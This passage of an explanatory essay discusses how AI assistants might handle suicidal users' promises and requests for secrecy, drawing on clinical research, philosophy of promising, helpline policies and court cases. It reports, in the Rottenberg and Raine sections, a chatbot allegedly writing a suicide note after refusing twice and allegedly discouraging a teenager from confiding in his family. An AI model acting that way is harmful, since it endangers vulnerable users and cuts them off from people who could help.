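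Larkin suggests a further compromise in which the patient starts the plan with software and a clinician reviews it with them. A user could do something similar by taking the assistant's draft to a doctor, a counsellor or a crisis line. The reviewer could notice, for example, that the only friend on the list lives three hours away, and could ring the user the following week. Many users will not do this, so the draft has to be usable without a review.

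The main disagreement is whether planning with an assistant replaces contact with people or leads to it, which a trial could test. Researchers could randomly assign users who had declined a referral to receive either another referral or help with a plan, then count how many contacted a crisis service or someone they knew within a day. Koko has already shown that such a study is possible with more than a thousand people. Testing whether the plans prevented suicide attempts would take many more participants and months of follow-up.

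## Smaller promises, and promises a user volunteers

A user who won't start a safety plan may still agree to one thing, such as waiting until morning, ringing a named person, going to sit with a flatmate or keeping an appointment. Any of these could be a line in a plan, but each is also a promise, so some of the objections to no-harm promises may apply.

### What sets a small promise apart

A small promise names something the person will do, and it covers hours or at most a few days. The person chooses it, preferably in their own words. If they don't manage it, nobody scolds them or withdraws help. "Promise me you'll ring your sister, or I can't keep talking to you" is not a small promise, because the assistant chose the act and attached a penalty.

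A promise to wait until morning is harder to classify, because waiting mostly means not doing something. Alone, it is a no-harm promise with a time limit, much like the one-hour versions that Drye and the Gouldings would accept. It becomes more useful when the person says how they will spend the time ("I'll sleep on my brother's sofa and ring the clinic when it opens"). The call to the clinic matters because a promise only to wait doesn't cover what the person will do afterwards, and a deadline can sound like permission to act once it passes.

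Small promises are also easier to follow up. If the user says their sister didn't answer, the assistant can help them think of someone else. But none of the trials described so far tested a small promise on its own, so the best clinical case for asking for commitments comes from therapies that include them.

### The commitment to treatment statement

Rudd and colleagues proposed replacing no-suicide contracts with a commitment to treatment statement, in which the patient commits to the treatment process and to living. It sets out what patient and clinician expect of each other. The patient agrees to speak honestly about the treatment, including about suicide, and to use named emergency services in a crisis.

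The patient does not have to give up suicide as an option. Rudd and colleagues would discuss giving it up around the middle of treatment, when the patient trusts the therapist, has had some relief and has learned ways to manage a crisis.

The clinician writes the statement by hand for the individual patient and attaches a crisis response plan. In the published example, the patient agrees to attend sessions or tell the therapist if they can't, to voice their feelings, especially negative ones, to do homework, and to take medication as prescribed. A relative often signs as a witness. The patient decides how long the agreement lasts. In a sample conversation, the therapist suggests six months or longer, the patient offers three, and the therapist accepts and arranges to review the agreement at that point.

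The statement differs less from a no-harm promise than Rudd and colleagues suggest. It says "I agree to make a commitment to living", which a patient could easily hear as a promise not to die. Its clause about emergency services closely resembles one that Rudd and colleagues list as common in no-suicide contracts. The main difference is that most of the statement concerns things the patient can do this week. A patient who misses one session can go to the next, and one who thinks the treatment is failing has agreed to say so.

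Rudd and colleagues acknowledged in 2006 that there was no direct evidence that the statement worked. They wanted researchers to test whether patients who signed one attended more sessions, used emergency care more often and engaged in less suicidal behaviour. Bryan's trial later tested the crisis response card, but not the statement. *A Standard Protocol for the Clinical Management of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* notes that the treatments that worked in randomised trials all included a clear statement of patients' personal responsibility and what was expected of them in treatment. That is some support for the idea, but effective treatments share many features, some of which may make no difference.

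### Commitment in dialectical behaviour therapy

Marsha Linehan, who developed dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), made commitment a formal stage of treatment. Before the main therapy begins, therapist and client decide whether to work together and on what terms. Clients must agree to work on ending life-threatening behaviour, and adults usually commit to at least a year, according to *DBT Agreements and Commitment Strategies*, a page from the training company Psychotherapy Academy.

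Miller, Rathus and Linehan (2007), in *Orienting Adolescents and Families to Treatment and Obtaining Commitment*, describe a version for teenagers that lasts 16 weeks, after which client and therapist can renew the agreement. They justify the extra effort by noting that up to 77% of suicidal adolescents miss their follow-up appointments or drop out early. The therapist begins by building a relationship, then asks about the teenager's long-term goals and connects the treatment to those goals.

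In their example, Jessica, who is 15, agrees not to kill herself but is reluctant to stop hurting herself, because it distracts her from anxiety and sadness. The therapist tells her that this makes sense and asks whether she would choose another way of getting relief if they could find one. Jessica doesn't know. The therapist continues with her commitment not to kill herself and keeps working towards a commitment to stop hurting herself.

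Jessica can also page her therapist between sessions when she feels an urge to hurt herself. Some teenagers don't like to bother a therapist at the weekend, so the therapist asks her to page on Tuesday night, when she is not in crisis, just to say hello. This lets her practice asking for help while it is easy. An assistant could similarly suggest that a user text the friend on their list that afternoon, about anything.

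DBT therapists also use familiar sales techniques. With the "foot in the door", the therapist asks for something small and then for something larger. The "door in the face" starts with the larger request. In the training slides *Building Commitment for Challenging Treatments*, a therapist asks the client to take suicide "off the table" for a full year, then asks for six months instead. A therapist may also play devil's advocate, arguing lightly against a commitment so that the client argues for it. Behavioral Tech's *Treatment Strategies to Help Clients Build the Lives They Want* suggests the line "Are you sure you’re up for this treatment? It’s a lot." The slides recommend playing devil's advocate when a client agrees straight away, so the therapist keeps asking questions at a point where an assistant may stop.

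DBT thus includes something very close to a no-harm promise. Psychotherapy Academy's *Suicide Risk Reduction* calls a spoken commitment to stay alive essential. This is a serious argument against ruling out all such requests, because trials support DBT for people who repeatedly harm themselves, and its therapists openly ask for these commitments.

But a DBT client receives a great deal in return, as the table shows.

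| Commitment | What the person agrees to | How long it lasts | What they get in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-harm promise in a chat | Not to hurt or kill themselves | Often unstated | Usually nothing |
| Commitment to treatment statement | To take part in treatment, speak honestly and use emergency services in a crisis | The patient decides | Treatment and a review of the agreement |
| DBT commitment | To stay in treatment and work on ending life-threatening behaviour | 16 weeks or a year, for example | Weekly sessions, coaching by phone and a team behind the therapist |
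| Small promise in a chat | To do one specific thing | Hours or a few days | Help with choosing it and preparing for it |

The client should also be free to refuse. Psychotherapy Academy states that DBT must be voluntary, so a patient who is required to have treatment should be able to choose another kind. Miller, Rathus and Linehan accept that teenagers in some hospitals and residential units have no choice about taking part, and advise therapists to give them some sense of control anyway.

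It is unclear how much the commitment stage contributes to DBT's results. *Beginning to Envision a Life Worth Living*, a paper on these early sessions, calls for more research on which strategies used in them lead to good outcomes. Evidence for DBT as a whole cannot show that asking for a commitment helps, let alone that it would help in a chat without therapy.

Some of the techniques could also do harm when an assistant uses them. A therapist who plays devil's advocate can see the client's face and correct a misunderstanding. If an assistant typed "Are you sure you can commit to staying alive?", a user could take it as agreement that they can't. The door-in-the-face technique begins with a request that the person will probably refuse, which is a poor thing to ask of someone who already feels like a failure. An assistant should leave both techniques to therapists.

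### What a promise to an AI assistant amounts to

Philosophers disagree about why promises bind people, and their theories have different implications for promises to software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes Thomas Scanlon's view, which is based on expectations. Suppose you deliberately lead someone to expect that you will do something, knowing that they want to be sure of it, and you both understand this. You must then do it unless they agree otherwise or you have a special justification. On this view, a promise to an assistant is weak at best, because it is doubtful that an assistant wants to be sure of anything in Scanlon's sense, and one that keeps no memory of the chat won't later expect the user to keep the promise.

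Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, argues that promises exist because people want authority over what others do, as well as information about it. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to hold you to it or release you.

It would be dangerous for an assistant to have the authority to release a user from a promise to stay alive. A user might write, "I promised you I'd still be here tomorrow. Please let me off." If the assistant has accepted the promise, the user is asking it for permission to die. Agreeing would be disastrous, and insisting on the promise would start an argument about what the user owes the assistant. The assistant could reply, "I can't give you permission to die, and I don't want to argue about a promise. Are you thinking of killing yourself tonight?" It should then help the user reach a person or an emergency service.

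Joseph Raz's theory helps explain why a promise might be useful to the person who makes it. On his view, a promise gives you a reason to do something and also a reason to disregard many of the reasons against it. Someone who has promised to ring their sister at nine does not have to decide again at nine whether they deserve her time.

Building on Raz, Riedener and Schwind argue in *The Point of Promises* that a promise strengthens and protects an existing reason, which must be a reason to do the thing for the other person's sake. If Alice promises Brandon that she will go out drinking alone, and he doesn't care what she does, she hasn't created a real obligation to him. A user's promise to an assistant to ring their sister may fail in the same way, because the call is for the user's benefit.

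A sceptic could use these theories to argue that an assistant should ignore promises altogether. A promise binds only if breaking it would wrong whoever received it. Nobody can wrong an assistant, so a promise to an assistant is not binding and is therefore empty.

Lott and Hasselberger (2025) argue in *With Friends Like These* that a person cannot be a friend to an AI agent, because it makes no sense to care about the agent's good for its own sake. Their argument supports the claim that nobody can wrong an assistant. People who think AI systems may have interests would disagree, but even they would hardly want a suicidal user to stay alive for the assistant's benefit.

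It is less certain that a promise binds only if breaking it would wrong the recipient. Many people feel bound by promises to the dead, who cannot be disappointed. The philosopher Nick Leonard gives the example of small children, who seem to be owed what they were promised even if they are too young to rely on it. These examples are a problem for theories that say promises bind because of the expectations they create, but they are weak evidence that promises to software bind, because children matter for their own sake and the dead once had wishes.

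The sceptic's last step is the weakest, because a promise can matter without binding anyone. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) uses Promise Theory, a framework for describing how people and machines work together, which treats a promise as a one-sided statement of intent that obliges nobody. In that sense, a user who types "I'll ring her at nine" has told the assistant what they plan to do, whatever kind of thing the assistant is. The user may also feel bound by the promise, and ashamed after breaking it, whether or not they owed anyone anything.

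The promise may also work as a vow to oneself, with the assistant as little more than the place where the person writes it down. Thomas Hobbes thought such vows were worthless, since anyone who can bind himself can also release himself. Others disagree. Connie Rosati regards promises to oneself as central examples of promising, because people who make them exercise authority over their own lives. Jorah Dannenberg thinks they protect choices we value from wearing away with time and hardship. Alida Liberman argues that people cannot revoke some vows.

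Hobbes's objection matters in practice for someone in crisis, because they can cancel a vow to stay alive just when they most need it. A vow to do something small and soon leaves them less time to change their mind. The assistant can also help the user write their own reason beside the vow ("I'm going to Jo's because I don't want to be alone with this"), so that when they read it later they also see why they made it.

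### Promises under pressure

Whether an assistant can learn anything from a user's promise depends partly on how the user came to make it. In *On Coerced Promises*, Chwang imagines a mugger whose victim has no cash, so he makes her promise at gunpoint to post him some money. Chwang argues that this promise gives her no moral reason to pay and gives the mugger little reason to think she intends to. But a diabetic who urgently needs sugar and promises to pay a shopkeeper tomorrow has made a real promise, because the pressure came from circumstances and not from another person.

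Chwang's point about evidence still applies if the user types "I promise" only to stop the questions, even though an assistant that keeps asking is not threatening them as a mugger would. Insisting on a promise can also make the promised act less likely. Owens describes someone who is happy to say they will give you a lift but hates to be bound. If you make them promise, they may resent it and back out at the first difficulty, so you do better to accept their stated intention. People in crisis may be particularly likely to react this way because, as McMyler and Pryjmachuk note, they may already be struggling for control. When a user writes "I'll probably ring Jo later", the assistant would do better to ask what time suits Jo than to ask for a promise.

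A promise that the user volunteers is more informative because the user chose the words. Seana Shiffrin makes a similar distinction about promises under duress. She thinks they can change a victim's moral situation if the victim proposed them, but not if the coercer dictated them. In *Promising Under Duress* (2019), Saprai argues that even dictated promises give the coercer rights. Few people would want that rule in a crisis chat, where a user would then owe something to an assistant that had worn them down.

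The assistant can also choose whether to accept a promise, and how much of it. Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which the other person is free to refuse. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another paper on Promise Theory, adds that the recipient can accept only part of an offer. If a user writes "I promise I'll be fine, I'm going to my mum's", the assistant can accept the plan to visit their mother without accepting the promise that they'll be fine.

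The three fictional cases below apply this to promises that users volunteer. The suggested replies are untested.

### "I promise I'm safe now"

Nadia tells an assistant that she has been thinking about killing herself. After two questions, she writes, "I promise I'm safe now. Can we get back to my essay?"

Nadia uses the word "promise", but she is describing how she is and has not agreed to do anything. She cannot keep or break this promise, because it is a statement of fact that could be true now and false by midnight. Thomas Aquinas made a similar distinction in the thirteenth century between oaths that vouch for a present or past fact and oaths about what someone will do.

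The assistant could reply, "I'm glad it feels safer. What's changed since you told me about those thoughts? Are you thinking of doing anything to hurt yourself tonight?" Thanking her and opening the essay would treat her words as proof. If it said it couldn't take her word for it, she might never mention the subject again.

Suppose Nadia answers that the thoughts come and go, that she won't act on them and that she is tired of talking about it. The assistant can respect her wish to move on and say, "OK, let's do the essay. If the thoughts get stronger later, who would you tell first?" She names her flatmate, and the assistant adds the number of a crisis line. It then helps with the essay and checks on her once more, in one sentence, before she leaves.

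How far the assistant should persist depends on what she said earlier. If she had mentioned only passing thoughts, more questions would start to resemble Kroll's crisis line, whose counsellors could not let a caller go without a promise. If she had described a plan and had the means nearby, her promise would give no reason to think either had changed. The assistant should then delay the essay and could say, "I believe you want this to be over. You told me there was something in your room that you'd thought of using. Could you go to your flatmate now and ask her to move it?"

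### "I'll wait until my friend gets here"

Marcus writes, "My friend Theo's coming over. I promise I won't do anything until he gets here." The assistant should welcome this promise because Marcus thought of it himself, it covers a short time, and it ends with another person in the room.

The plan depends on Theo, though, and Marcus cannot promise on Theo's behalf. Promise Theory's basic rule is that each party can make promises only about itself. Theo might stop for food on the way, or think he is coming round to watch football. The assistant could reply, "Asking Theo over is a really good step. How long will he be, and does he know why you need him?"

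Theo is forty minutes away and doesn't know. "Could you text him now?" the assistant writes. "You could say, 'I'm having suicidal thoughts and I don't want to be alone. Please come straight here and stay with me.' While you wait, go somewhere with other people if you can, and keep away from anything you've thought of using. If he's late, or it gets worse, ring the crisis line straight away." Marcus has made no further promises, but his first one is now much more likely to help him.

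The promise also ends when Theo arrives, so the assistant should ask what Marcus wants to happen next, such as Theo staying the night and helping him ring the clinic in the morning. If Marcus says he isn't sure he can wait forty minutes, the assistant should stop planning around Theo and direct Marcus to emergency help at once. If Marcus stops replying, the assistant cannot tell whether Theo arrived.

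### "I broke my promise"

Beth comes back after a week and says, "I promised you I wouldn't hurt myself and I did it last night. I'm so sorry." The assistant should first find out whether she is in danger. It can say, "Thank you for telling me. Are you injured, or do you need medical help? Are you having thoughts of killing yourself now?" If she needs urgent care, getting it comes before anything else.

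If she doesn't, the assistant should respond to her shame. Telling her that she is forgiven would confirm that she had wronged the assistant. Promises to software may not count, according to some of the philosophers above, but telling her so would belittle something that mattered to her. The assistant could write, "You don't owe me an apology. It sounds as if you really wanted to keep that promise. What was last night like?" If it cannot see the earlier conversation, it should say so and ask her what she promised.

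In an example from Riedener and Schwind that fits Beth, Nathan promises his children to give up tobacco, then smokes a handful of cigarettes at a party. He should apologise, but he should also go on not smoking, because the reason for the promise is still as good. Beth's reasons for not wanting to hurt herself also still hold after last night. The assistant can ask what they are without treating them as an obligation.

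The assistant can then help Beth work out what went wrong. DBT therapists do this first when a client has self-harmed since the last session. Beth might explain that she had meant to ring her sister but didn't want to wake her after midnight. A good small promise would be to text her sister today and ask whether it is all right to ring at any hour. If Beth doesn't send the text, she and the assistant can talk about what made it difficult.

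One DBT rule would be harmful if an assistant adopted it. In Miller, Rathus and Linehan's example, the therapist tells Jessica to page before she acts on an urge, because paging afterwards doesn't help. Jessica will see her therapist within days whatever happens, but Beth may have told nobody except the assistant. If the assistant were less welcoming after a lapse than before one, Beth would have a reason to hide the next lapse.

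Beth may well end by writing, "I promise it won't happen again." The assistant can reply, "I can tell how much you want that. You don't have to promise me. If it's midnight and your sister doesn't pick up, who could you try next?"

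## Requests for secrecy

Users also ask the assistant for promises, and "promise you won't tell anyone" is one of the hardest requests to answer. The user may end the conversation if the assistant refuses, but saying yes would usually be untrue, because the assistant doesn't control who can read what the user has typed.

### Four things the user might want

An assistant can respect a user's privacy by letting them decide whom to tell about their distress and how much to say. A promise of secrecy has no exceptions, unlike confidentiality, which has stated exceptions that therapists usually explain at the start. Helping a user hide their distress goes further than staying silent, because it is meant to mislead other people.

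| What the user wants | How they might put it | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | "I don't want my mum to know the details" | Respect it, and help the user decide what to share |
| Confidentiality | "Is this just between us?" | Explain briefly who can see the conversation |
| A secrecy promise | "Swear you'll never tell anyone, whatever happens" | Decline, give the reason and keep talking |
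| Help with hiding | "Write a text so my flatmate thinks I'm fine" | Decline, and offer wording that is true |

Refusing the last two requests can seem harsh, but it need not reduce the user's privacy. Suppose Leila, a fictional user who has described suicidal thoughts, wants to text her worried flatmate that she has had a great day. The assistant could write, "I don't want to help her think you're fine when you've told me you're not. You don't have to explain everything, though. How about, 'Today's been rough and I don't want to talk about it yet, but could you sit with me tonight?'" That text asks the flatmate for company without mentioning suicide.

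Some research on teenagers supports separating privacy from secrecy. The Hospitalist reported on a study that followed adolescents from age 13. In it, Tom Frijns distinguished between not telling parents things and keeping secrets from them. Only secrecy predicted later emotional and behavioural problems. The study wasn't about suicide, and unhappy teenagers may have more to hide.

### Why people keep suicidal thoughts to themselves

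Many people hide suicidal thoughts even from their own therapist. In a survey of 547 therapy clients, 31% admitted lying to their therapist about suicidal thoughts and 10% about a past attempt (Blanchard, 2017, *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy*). Among 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a professional, 39% had never told that professional about those thoughts, according to Life in Mind's *Non-disclosing youth*.

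*It is never okay to talk about suicide* (Blanchard and Farber, 2018) reports the reasons 66 clients gave for concealing suicidal thoughts. Seventy per cent feared practical consequences outside therapy, mainly involuntary hospitalisation, which clients expected even if they disclosed only mild thoughts. Shame also mattered, but less. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled.

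Some clients in Blanchard's dissertation feared a change of medication, damage to their career or studies, or pain for people they loved. Some wanted to keep suicide available as an option. When asked what the therapist could do, many wanted an explanation of how likely they were to end up in hospital, and others wanted the therapist to ask about suicide directly. An assistant can ask about suicide directly, but it is much less able to explain what a particular clinician or hospital would do.

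These are people's own accounts of their motives, and men and members of minorities were under-represented. *Truth and consequences* (Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues, 2003) instead compared what adolescents reported under different confidentiality rules. Fewer reported suicidal thoughts when researchers warned that they would break confidentiality over them. The adolescents were taking part in research, not asking for help, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a crisis chat, but it is hard to believe that there would be no effect.

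More recent studies found the same fear in other groups. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, a 2026 analysis of TikTok posts, found that about a third of the videos presented disclosure as leading to punishment, though people who post about concealment are not a random sample. For *I just held it to myself*, also from 2026, researchers interviewed people who had been suicidal during pregnancy or after a birth. One had told her therapist that she had suicidal thoughts, but not that she had a plan and intended to act on it.

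Worries about confidentiality may also deter the people who most need help. NEJM Clinician summarised interviews with 1,123 boys and 1,315 girls from a national American study. Boys who gave confidentiality as a reason for avoiding health care had higher rates of depressive symptoms, suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts than boys who did not.

The evidence is mixed on whether people are more honest with software. In one study covered by Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It*, nearly 60% of people who reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than a day later. But Blanchard cites a study of 355 clients at a college counselling centre in which 13.8% denied suicidal thoughts on a form and then admitted them to a counsellor. How the question is asked, and what the person expects to happen if they say yes, may matter as much as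 whether a human is asking.

### What another person can do

An assistant has a practical reason to keep suggesting that the user tell someone, even if doing so is very frightening. Another person can sit with the user, move a dangerous object or notice that the user has stopped answering, which an assistant in a chat can't do. Most of a safety plan's later steps also need somebody who knows at least part of what is going on.

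There is less direct evidence that disclosure itself protects people. Trials of brief contact and caring letters suggest that hearing from others can help, but staff started that contact, and they already knew of the patients. It is difficult to compare people who have told someone with people who haven't, because those with milder thoughts may find them easier to talk about. Telling someone can also go badly if, for example, a friend panics or a parent gets angry. Most clients in Blanchard's survey thought concealment had made no difference to their therapy, although a quarter thought it had held them back.

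Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's chat log and has been suicidal herself, is more certain of the benefit. She told NPR that telling a real human how you feel is an act of recovery. In Frances (2025), *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, she argues that chatbots should act less like therapists and more like bridges to people, and should push harder for human contact as the user's distress rises.

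The evidence supports asking a user what they fear and helping them choose someone safe to confide in, but not claiming that disclosure always helps.

### Sophie Rottenberg and the listener that does not report

Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, told NPR that when the family went in to see her daughter in the mornings, they could tell she had been on her phone for a while, but it didn't occur to them that she was spending hours with a chatbot. Months after Rottenberg's death, her best friend asked to see her laptop, and the family learned of the conversations, which filled a log of nearly 1,800 pages.

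Reiley believes that without ChatGPT, her daughter Sophie would have shown more of her distress to her friend, her therapist or her parents, "and she might be alive today". She has also written that AI "catered to Sophie's impulse to hide the worst". By Reiley's account, ChatGPT suggested that Sophie confide in loved ones, but it also wrote a suicide note for her after twice refusing. OpenAI told NPR that the situation was heartbreaking, that ChatGPT was no substitute for professional care, and that its safeguards were designed to guide users to real-world help.

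Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker who once hid her own suicidal thoughts from her parents, replied to Reiley in Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025). She thinks it is unfair to blame ChatGPT for the secrecy. People confided in diaries and unsent letters long before chatbots existed, and a book from almost 200 years ago described patients who hid their intentions to avoid suspicion. By her calculation, two-thirds of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in the week before, though some may have been telling the truth at the time. She argues that far fewer suicidal people would confide in ChatGPT if it began notifying the police or hotline staff. She would rather people talk to a chatbot that doesn't report them than be alone with their thoughts, provided it gives no harmful advice or encouragement.

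A reader objected that this proviso was not safe, and that a diary doesn't answer back or encourage anyone to keep a secret. Freedenthal agreed that chatbots must meet the minimum conditions first. Another reader, whose husband had died by suicide, wrote that being able to say she was suicidal without anyone calling the police had helped save her life.

The two women disagree mainly about what Rottenberg would have done without ChatGPT. If she would have told nobody, ChatGPT was at least company. If she would eventually have told her best friend, ChatGPT may have eased her distress just enough that she didn't. People often hid such thoughts before chatbots existed, so her secrecy doesn't show that ChatGPT kept her from telling anyone, and nobody can establish from one log whether it did.

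Whether users deterred by reporting confide in someone else matters for policy, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 100 suicidal users would confide in an assistant that never reports anyone, but only 60 would confide in one that does. If the other 40 talk to nobody, conversations with the reporting assistant must do about two-thirds more good on average to do the same total good. If half of those 40 turn to a friend instead, as Reiley's argument suggests some would, the required increase is smaller. Researchers don't know how many users reporting deters or how many of those would turn to someone else.

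Freedenthal's argument is about whether an assistant should report people, while Reiley's complaint is largely that the chatbot helped her daughter hide. An assistant can refuse both to report users and to help them hide. In *Chatbots and Suicide* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025), Freedenthal lists discouraging people from confiding in others among the most dangerous things a chatbot can do, and urges people with suicidal thoughts to talk to a human and "not only with a chatbot".

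Users sometimes set up the assistant to help them hide a crisis. Whiteside describes scripts that people share online for building an AI therapist, some of which forbid it to refer users to professionals or any outside help. She suggests the chatbot reply that it is a machine and can't act as a therapist, then ask who in the user's life they might talk to. An assistant could accept the rest of such a script, including the name and tone, and still ignore the ban on referrals.

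### The allegation in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide in 2025 at the age of 16, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and presented itself as the one who really understood him. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. In a November 2025 court filing, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

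Both sides' accounts could be accurate on this point. An assistant could recommend help a hundred times and still, in a few replies, persuade a teenager that his family wouldn't understand. The number of referrals therefore doesn't settle the allegation, and a court would need to look at what ChatGPT wrote when the teenager in the case talked about telling someone.

No court has decided whether the allegation is true. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge joined the case with about a dozen others (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In July, Swift (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026) reported that lawyers expected at least 50 lawsuits and that the litigation could take years. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit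 Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

### Who can see a conversation

The person most likely to read a user's chats is probably someone who picks up their phone or laptop, as Rottenberg's friend did. The company that runs the assistant also stores the conversation and uses software to scan it for signs of danger, and its staff may read it. At OpenAI, for example, a small trained team reviews a conversation before the company sends a Trusted Contact alert.

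In a proposed class action filed in September 2026, two ChatGPT users allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). In a separate privacy suit, OpenAI argued that its terms expressly tell users that their prompts may be disclosed to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). If ChatGPT promised a user secrecy, it would contradict OpenAI's position in that suit.

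Courts can also order companies to hand over conversations. In American law, privilege keeps much of what a patient tells a psychotherapist from being used as evidence, but no court appears to have extended it to a chatbot acting as a therapist. The 2026 rulings on AI chats concern people who used a chatbot to work on a legal case, not as a therapist.

In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff held that documents a criminal defendant had made with a public AI tool were not privileged. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* gives two of the reasons: the defendant had not acted on his lawyer's instructions, and he had been told that his data might go to third parties. A federal magistrate judge in Michigan, by contrast, protected the ChatGPT queries of a civil litigant who had no lawyer. A Texas judge ruled similarly in June (Foley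 & Lardner, *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts*, 2026), as did a New York judge who blocked a subpoena for a user's records (The Law Reporters, *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*, 2026).

These later rulings would do little to protect someone in crisis. They rest on the work-product doctrine, which protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit, so they do not cover a conversation about wanting to die. If the user later went through a custody dispute or a disability claim, the other side could ask for a record of that conversation.

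On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the release of most of the ChatGPT conversations of the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February. OpenAI had wanted to keep them sealed. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the judge found that the company had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic messages, applied to ChatGPT. The case involved mass violence and great public interest in the logs, and most users' conversations will never reach a court. To promise a user secrecy, though, an assistant would have to guarantee that no court will ever release their conversation.

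### Police and helplines

Companies treat danger to others differently from danger to oneself. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might report an imminent threat to other people to the police. It said it wasn't reporting self-harm cases, for privacy reasons, and it doesn't seem to have announced a different rule for suicidal adults since. The Tumbler Ridge shooting has added to the pressure to report more. The Canadian Press reports that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted them.

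Different rules may apply to minors. According to Speaking of Suicide, Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI would notify parents or the authorities when a child or teenager revealed suicidal thoughts. An assistant therefore can't promise a 15-year-old that nobody will be notified. It also can't assume that somebody will be, as the failed parent alerts in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests showed.

Users who fear the police often want to know whether a helpline would call the police, and helplines differ on this. Counsellors at the 988 Lifeline first try to agree with the caller on a way to stay safe. If they can't agree on anything less intrusive and believe that someone's life is in immediate danger, they may send emergency services without consent. Samaritans has traditionally given more weight to the caller's decision, and its volunteers don't normally send help to an adult who is able to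 decide and doesn't want it. They make exceptions, for instance when a court orders disclosure, a child is at risk or the caller can no longer decide.

A crisis line that may send help without the caller's consent can reach someone who is no longer able to ask for it, but people who dread a police visit may never call. A line that leaves the decision to the caller may hear from more of these people, but it will sometimes have to respect a refusal that the caller would have regretted. Nobody seems to have shown which approach prevents more deaths.

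Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells Claude not to make "categorical claims about the confidentiality or involvement of authorities" when it directs users to helplines, because such assurances are inaccurate and circumstances vary. This rules out promising that a helpline will never call the police, which could leave a user feeling tricked if an officer came to the door, and also saying that it will send someone round, which could stop the user from ringing at all.

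Claude can still explain how helplines handle confidentiality. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* tells users that helplines generally keep conversations confidential, that the main exception is an immediate and serious risk to safety, and that responders will typically try to work with the caller first. It adds that callers can stay anonymous and can ask about the rules when they connect. An assistant could say briefly: "They usually keep calls private, but some may send help if they think your life is in immediate danger. You can ask what their rules are before you tell them anything else."

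Some users have had a bad experience with a crisis service. Anthropic instructs Claude to acknowledge it without agreeing that all future help will be bad too. That seems right, because the user's fear comes from a real experience, and a cheerful assurance that helplines are safe would sound as if the assistant hadn't listened.

### Answering an adult

Some therapists partly address clients' fear of being hospitalized by promising openness about what will happen, rather than secrecy. In *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* (2025), therapists who treat people connected with the military describe telling clients early on that having suicidal thoughts doesn't necessarily mean going to hospital. They also assure clients that if hospital ever became a possibility, they would discuss it together and there would be no surprises.

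An assistant can copy the openness but not the assurance, since the company might act without the model knowing. Suppose Owen, who is 41, writes, "I've been thinking about ending it. Promise you won't tell anyone." If the product has no way of alerting anyone, the assistant could reply:

"I'm glad you told me. I can't promise that, because the company keeps these chats and staff can sometimes read them. I can't contact anyone myself, and I won't pressure you about who to tell. Are you thinking of killing yourself tonight?"

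The assistant keeps the explanation to one sentence because Owen needs the question at the end more than a privacy notice. If he wants to know more about who can read the chat, the assistant can tell him. If he has switched on an alert that notifies someone he trusts, "I can't contact anyone" would be misleading, and the assistant should remind him of the alert instead.

Lothen-Kline's result suggests that some people will say less once they are told the limits of confidentiality. But a false promise of secrecy only postpones that problem until the user finds out, and in the meantime it confirms their belief that nobody else should know. It would also be odd for the assistant to promise secrecy and then suggest that the user call their brother.

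Owen might answer, "Then forget I said anything." The assistant can write, "You don't have to tell me anything you'd rather keep to yourself. I'd still like to help you get through tonight. What are you worried would happen if someone knew?" If he says he can't face the police again, they can talk about which person or service feels least risky to him. If he says he is about to act, the assistant should plainly direct him to emergency help at once, even though he wants privacy.

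### Answering a minor

Priya, who is 14, writes, "I keep thinking about killing myself. You can't tell my mum. Promise?" The assistant could reply:

"Thank you for telling me. I can't promise to keep it secret, and depending on how your account is set up, a parent might get an alert. This is too much to deal with on your own, and I'd like to help you tell an adult you trust. Are you safe right now, or do you think you might hurt yourself tonight?"

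Owen can decide that he isn't ready to tell anybody, and unless he is in immediate danger, the assistant can accept that for the evening. With Priya, it should keep suggesting that she tell an adult. Teenagers who tell anyone about such thoughts mostly tell a friend, and a 14-year-old friend sworn to secrecy is then burdened too. Anthropic's child-safety rules for Claude also prohibit content that would isolate a minor from trusted adults. The rule is aimed at grooming, but an assistant that agreed to be the only one who knew would also be isolating her.

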